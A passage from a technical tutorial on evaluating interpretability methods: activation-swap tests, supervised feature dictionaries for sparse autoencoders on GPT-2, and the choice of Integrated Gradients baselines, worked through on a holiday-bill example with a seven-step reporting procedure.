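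We run each of the two multiplying networks on the original input (2, 3), replacing one unit's value at a time with its value from a run on (5, 1).

| Unit copied | Old value | New value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, x₁ | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Network A, x₂ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Network B, s | 5 | 6 | 8.75 |
| Network B, d | −1 | 4 | 2.25 |

If the first unit holds x₁, the output after the swap should be 5 × 3 = 15. Network A outputs 15, but Network B outputs 8.75, as the sum-and-difference calculation predicts. The swap therefore distinguishes two networks that no change to the input could tell apart.

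But the test assumes that single units are the right things to swap, and many methods look for a direction in the activations instead. Network A also represents the sum, along the direction that weights its two units equally. If we move the activations along that direction until the sum is 6, the difference stays at −1, the units become 2.5 and 3.5, and the output is again 8.75. In this layer, A and B hold the same information along different axes, so a method that can choose any direction will find the sum in both. The networks differ in the next step, where B holds the two squares, 25 and 1, and A holds only the product, 6.

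A swap can also create a state that the model never reaches by itself, such as one that combines a sum from one input with a difference from another. This is the same problem that off-distribution inputs cause, but inside the network. If a prediction then fails, the proposed variable may be wrong, or the combination may have disturbed something else.

A good test also checks what should stay the same. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes RAVEL, a benchmark that gives a high score only if swapping activations changes the intended attribute and leaves unrelated ones alone. For example, swapping the feature that supposedly holds a scientist's birth year should change the model's answer about the year but not about the profession. RAVEL swaps activations only at the last token of a name, so it can miss information that the model spreads over several tokens or layers.

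### Comparing SAE features with supervised ones

Swapping one proposed variable at a time doesn't show whether a whole set of SAE features captures what a model uses for a task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) built a reference set for comparison, using a task that researchers had already studied in detail. The task is for GPT-2 Small to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

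They described each sentence by three attributes, namely the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. For every value of each attribute, they computed a vector from the activations a. For Mary as the name that appears once, it is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{Mary appears once}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

This is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the right answer, minus the average over all sentences. The overall average plus one vector for each of the three attributes gives an approximation of the activation for any sentence. Makelov and colleagues call the full set of vectors a supervised feature dictionary, because people supplied the attributes. They then tested it in several ways:

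- Sufficiency: they replaced the real activations with the approximations and checked whether the model still preferred "Mary" to "John". Its normal preference is a difference of about 3.3 between the two log probabilities.
- Necessity: they kept only the overall average and whatever the approximation had missed. If the approximation captures everything useful, the model should do as badly as with the average alone.
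- Control: they subtracted the vector for one name and added the vector for another, which should change the model's answer accordingly.

Researchers can run the same tests on SAEs, even if the SAE features point in different directions from the supervised vectors. Makelov and colleagues found that some SAEs trained on sentences from this task allowed edits about as effective as those made with the supervised dictionary. They also found that SAEs tend to split what seems to be one concept into many features. An SAE whose features work well as a group could therefore fail a test that requires a single feature per concept.

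If the activations contain no linear trace of an attribute, its supervised vectors shrink to zero as the dataset grows, so an invented attribute won't appear to be represented. The approach assumes that each attribute is either present or absent, and adds a fixed vector when present. That is plausible for names but not for quantities such as the strength of a sentiment. Venhoff and colleagues relax this assumption by fitting a strength for each vector. They also use attribution patching to find the relevant parts of the model automatically, which let them test SAEs on models up to the size of Gemma-2-2B. Their reference features therefore depend on gradient estimates, which were reliable for one of the robot models discussed earlier and nearly useless for the other.

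The most important assumption is the choice of attributes, which Makelov and colleagues call a crucial modelling decision. They chose theirs because earlier work had found them to be central to how GPT-2 solves the task. When they tried another set, the resulting features were close to the original ones after something like a change of variables. The multiplying networks have the same ambiguity. A dictionary built from x₁ and x₂ and one built from s and d both reproduce the first layer of network B exactly, and both would get perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, although B squares only s and d.

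## A worked comparison of baselines, and what to report

A model small enough to solve by hand can show how the baseline, the edits and the measure of agreement affect one another. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1x_2+x_3$$

This could be the bill for a holiday flat, in hundreds of euros, for x₁ nights at a rate of x₂ a night plus a cleaning fee of x₃. For two nights at €300 a night and a fee of €100, the input is (2, 3, 1) and the output is 7. Suppose the mean of the training data is (1, 1, 1).

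### Scores from four baselines

The gradient is x₂ for the first feature, x₁ for the second and 1 for the third. From a baseline of zero, the path runs through the points (2α, 3α, α), so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha=3,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=3,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_3=1\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha=1$$

The output at the baseline is 0, and the scores sum to 7 − 0 = 7, as completeness requires.

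From the mean, the path runs through (1 + α, 1 + 2α, 1), so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=1\int_0^1(1+2\alpha)\,d\alpha=2,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=2\int_0^1(1+\alpha)\,d\alpha=3,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_3=0\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha=0$$

The output at the mean is 2, and the scores sum to 7 − 2 = 5. The fee scores 0 because it is exactly average.

Averaging the two sets of scores gives (2.5, 3, 0.5). These sum to 6, which is 7 minus 1, the average of the two baseline outputs. Running IG once from the point halfway between the baselines would instead give (2.625, 3.125, 0.5), which sums to 6.25.

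The last baseline is an edited twin of the input, (0, 3, 1), with the same rate and fee but no nights. Only x₁ changes along the path, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=2\int_0^1 3\,d\alpha=6,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=0\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=0,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_3=0\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha=0$$

The output at the twin is 1, and the scores sum to 7 − 1 = 6. The averaged scores also sum to 6, but that total is divided among the features in a completely different way.

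The gradients here change at a constant rate along each path, so a single gradient at the midpoint gives the exact integral. The usual ten-step sum from the zero baseline gives (3.3, 3.3, 1), with a completeness gap of 0.6.

### Edit effects for the same input

Setting one feature at a time to zero lowers the output from 7 to 1, 1 and 6, so the edit effects are (6, 6, 1). Setting one feature at a time to its mean gives outputs of 4, 3 and 7, so the effects are (3, 4, 0).

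| Reference values | IG scores | Sum | Edit effects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (3, 3, 1) | 7 | (6, 6, 1) | 13 |
| Mean | (2, 3, 0) | 5 | (3, 4, 0) | 7 |
| Edited twin | (6, 0, 0) | 6 | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |

In every row, the edits rank the features in the same order as the matching IG scores. As in the deletion tests on flat prices, each baseline does well when the test uses that baseline's values. This agreement shows that the scores and the edits are based on the same comparison, but not that it is the comparison the user needs.

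The twin's scores also have the right sizes, but completeness guarantees that. Similarly, the arithmetic guarantees clean maps from the perfect counterfactual baselines of Geiger and colleagues.

#### Why the effects add up to more than the change

Let r₁ and r₂ be the reference values, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the distances from them to the input. Then

$$x_1x_2-r_1r_2=r_2\Delta_1+r_1\Delta_2+\Delta_1\Delta_2$$

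The last term is present only when both x₁ and x₂ differ from their baseline values. Resetting either one removes it, so adding the two edit effects counts it twice. With zeros, the term is 2 × 3 = 6, so the edit effects add up to 13 instead of 7. With means, it is 1 × 2 = 2, so they add up to 7 instead of 5. As with the beak and tail, IG gives half of the term to each feature, so the scores for x₁ and x₂ are each 3 below their edit effects in the first row and 1 below in the second.

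*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a stricter test called Sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n features to sum to the effect of removing those features together. IG from zero passes for nights and rate, since 3 + 3 = 6 and removing both lowers the output by 6. It fails for nights and fee, because their scores sum to 4 but removing both lowers the output by 7. The paper proves that the methods it compares, including IG, pass for every n only when the model behaves linearly. When a feature's score differs from the effect of editing it alone, removing it together with the features it interacts with can show whether the interaction explains the gap.

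### Seven steps for a real model

#### 1. State the comparison

A report should state which output the scores explain, what counts as a feature, and what the input is compared with. "Which features matter to this bill?" is too vague, because every row of the table could be an answer. For "Why is this bill higher than it would be for an average booking?", the appropriate baseline is the mean.

Choosing zero as the baseline also needs a justification. In the hand-built networks of *WOMBAT*, an atom whose features are all zero neither sends nor receives signals, so zero means that the atom is absent. Few trained models are guaranteed to behave this way. The statement of the baseline isn't specific enough if two colleagues read it and pick different reference values.

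#### 2. Fix the baseline before seeing the edits

Anyone who has measured the effects (3, 4, 0) can then choose the mean baseline and report perfect agreement. Researchers should therefore record the baseline, the replacement value, the measure of agreement and the result that would count as a failure before measuring the effects. Holding back some inputs also helps, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did when they reserved 10,103 sentences for evaluation and fitted nothing on them.

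Dhawan (2026) worked this way in *FlyHack* with flyvis, a network whose wiring follows that of the fruit fly's visual system. One prediction was that at least 35 of 50 trained copies would respond as a fly does to a still pattern that appears to move. Only three copies did so for each version, and none did for both. Dhawan reported the failure even though no outside party had timestamped the predictions.

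A warning sign at this step is a baseline that nobody can justify without mentioning the results.

#### 3. Check that the output responds to the edits

An edit that doesn't affect the output can't test an attribution, so Xie and Al-Moubayed first checked whether their edits changed GPT-2's output. Edits fail this check if they move the output the wrong way about as often as the right way, or if their effects are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Dhawan ran every edit three times, and the effect rankings from any two runs correlated at 0.98 or higher.

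Expressing an edit's effect as a share of the model's response needs care when the response is very small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the effect. For example, Dhawan studied two of flyvis's responses: its normal response to moving stripes and a reversed response to stripes that keep swapping light and dark. In six of ten copies of the model, the reversed response was at most about 2 per cent as strong as the normal one.

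#### 4. Add control edits

If a control, such as a paraphrase or a pass through the editing tool with no edit requested, changes the output as much as the edits do, the edits are not evidence about the feature.

Another useful control is a case that should fail. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce flyvis's behaviour while every other connection carried only its average signal. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections. But only three of the 16 sets contained a route from the light-sensing cells to the output, so the other 13 could not have been processing the film. The averages came from the same film and therefore carried information about its direction of motion. Dhawan's main analysis used averages from other films instead.

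#### 5. Choose the measure of agreement

Rank correlation compares two orderings, and equals 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. AUROC depends only on whether relevant features rank above irrelevant ones. An error measure such as mean absolute error compares the values themselves. The table applies all three to the holiday bill. It uses (3, 4, 0), the effects of setting features to their means, as the right answer, and counts nights and rate as relevant.

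| IG baseline | AUROC | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Zero and mean, averaged | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Edited twin | 0.75 | 0 | 2.33 |

Neither AUROC nor the error in size distinguishes the first three baselines. The errors in size match because the mean baseline loses half the interaction on two features, which happens to add as much error as using the wrong reference. Rank correlation distinguishes the zero baseline from the mean baseline, but three features are far too few to trust it.

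The same thing happens in a trained network. Flyvis has 604 kinds of connection between cell types. Dhawan replaced the signal of each kind in turn with a reference and recorded the effect on the output, then scored the connections with IG, using either that reference or zero as the baseline. The rank correlations below are for the normal response to moving stripes. The AUROC figures, averaged over both responses, measure how well IG finds the 20 connections with the largest effects.

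| IG baseline | Replacement in the edit | Rank correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.936 |
| Zero | Mean from other films | 0.122 | 0.918 |
| Mean from other films | Mean from other films | 0.565 | 0.947 |
| Zero | Signal from the other kind of stripes | 0.218 | 0.927 |
| Signal from the other kind of stripes | Signal from the other kind of stripes | 0.638 | 0.948 |

The choice of baseline hardly changes AUROC, but it matters for ranking the effects. When the edit uses means, zero-baseline scores have almost no rank correlation with the effects. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a good shortlist, since IG's top 20 contained only about half of the true top 20 in every row.

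Matching the baseline to the edit didn't bring the rank correlation close to 1 either. IG moves all the connections together, while each edit changes only one. A single gradient multiplied by the change in the signal did better, reaching 0.884 with means from other films. The holiday bill suggests why, since its gradient at the input times the distance to the mean is (3 × 1, 2 × 2, 1 × 0) = (3, 4, 0). These are exactly the edit effects, because the bill is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed. Single edits therefore favour the gradient in models of this kind, but a saturating model would reverse the result.

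Some measures need extra conditions:

- AUROC has no value when every feature is relevant or none is. *WOMBAT* leaves out molecules that consist entirely of the structure its network detects. For molecules without the structure, it checks that no atom's score is an outlier.
- Measures that first turn scores into a yes/no map depend on the cut-off. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) found that the cut-off alone can change which method ranks best, since IG does best with low cut-offs and LIME with higher ones.
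- *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing attributions on artificial time series, includes errors measured against a mask of ones and zeros. By that standard a correct score of 3 is wrong by 2, so an error in size makes sense only against effects in the same units.

Infidelity, a common error in size, has a similar trap. As Sarpong and Commey define it, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

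Here φ is the list of scores and I is a random list of changes subtracted from the input. The formula multiplies each score by the corresponding change, so the scores must be per unit. An IG score already includes the distance from the baseline, so the user has to divide by that distance first. With a baseline of zero, the nights feature scores 3 over a distance of 2, or 1.5 per night.

When two reasonable measures disagree, researchers need to explain why before picking a winner. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compared attributions for two classes on eight artificial datasets. Attributions for class 1 matched the known regions better on seven of the datasets, but attributions for class 0 scored better on six when the test was to change the top-ranked points and measure the effect on the output. Averaging over both classes and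 both measures would have hidden this disagreement.

#### 6. Repeat with a second replacement value

Repeating the attribution with a second replacement shows which conclusions depend on the first. For the holiday bill, nights and rate outrank the fee with both zeros and means. Nights and rate tie when the replacement is zeros, but the rate comes first when it is means. In flyvis, only about six of the 20 most important connections were the same under all three replacements.

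The baseline should change along with the replacement, or the second test may only repeat the mismatch in the table above. It also helps to run the model on an input made entirely of replacement values. Picard and colleagues did this with images and found that, for most of the replacements they tested, the network still predicted some class with confidence, which means those replacements add evidence of their own when they remove a feature.

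If a conclusion reverses under the second replacement, the statement from the first step should determine which result applies. If it can't, the conclusion isn't ready to report.

#### 7. Correct for multiple tests

Four baselines, two replacements and three measures make 24 tests. At the usual 5 per cent level, about one of them will look significant even if no attribution has any relation to the effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings, q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

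$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The k smallest p-values then count as significant. With 24 tests and q = 0.05, if only one result is significant, its p-value must be about 0.002 or less.

Xie and Al-Moubayed's uncorrected tables contain more than 30 tests, and two had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. They also repeated one experiment with ten random draws of 20 SAE features. After correction, none of the 80 tests for their linear probe or the 70 for the other probe was significant.

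Correction doesn't make up for a small sample, though. The correlation between the sizes of the linear probe's SHAP scores and the measured effects was −0.083 in one draw of 20 features, but averaged 0.264 over ten draws. When the researchers used all 116 available features and changed them only at the last token, four of eight tests survived correction for the linear probe and two of seven for the other probe. If a result changes sign from one draw to another, that is a reason to measure more features before testing anything else.

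### What to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, the input and the exact output explained |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores for display |
| R3 | The baseline or baseline distribution |
| R4 | How the method replaces absent features |
| R5 | The path and number of steps, or the sampling plan |
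| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies |
| R7 | Approximation error, random seeds and variation between runs |
| R8 | Whether the scores change when the weights or training labels are random |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| R10 | Known failure modes that may apply |

Five items directly concern the baseline. R3 covers the baseline itself, including the number of samples if it is a distribution. R4 covers the choice between marginal and conditional replacement, and R5 covers the route from the baseline to the input. R7 shows whether the scores have settled, and R10 covers blind spots, such as a fee that scores 0 because it is average. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unnamed or present their scores as the only correct ones. That is reasonable, but researchers can name their baseline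 and still have chosen the wrong one for their question.

R9 should cover baselines too, because deletion and insertion tests need a replacement value. The checklist doesn't require researchers to state that value. One of its model answers describes IG on a photograph classifier, with a blurred baseline, 200 steps and an integration error below 1 per cent, but gives an insertion score of 0.74 without specifying what filled the missing pixels. If the same blur filled them, the test favoured the blurred baseline.

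The larger omission is that a study could complete all ten checklist items without comparing any attribution score with a known answer. Sarpong and Commey state that no ground-truth attribution exists to measure against, but they also call tests with planted shortcuts a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on. They cite those tests among the sources for R9 but don't include them in the item itself. Their summary of the evidence to provide for path methods such as IG leaves out R9. The checklist also has no entry for when the researchers chose the baseline, which control edits they ran, or how many comparisons they tried.

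An eleventh item could cover these points briefly. For the holiday bill, R3 and the new item together might read as follows:

The scores divide the €500 difference between the €700 bill and the €200 baseline bill, which is for one night at €100 with a €100 fee. We chose this baseline before measuring any edits. IG gives €200 to nights, €300 to the rate and nothing to the fee. Resetting only nights to its baseline value lowers the bill by €300, resetting only the rate lowers it by €400, and resetting only the fee changes nothing. These reductions add up to €200 more than the total difference because nights and rate are multiplied together. With zero as both the baseline and the replacement value, nights and rate tie, and both still rank above the fee. We ran no control edits because the formula is exact, and we ran no significance tests.
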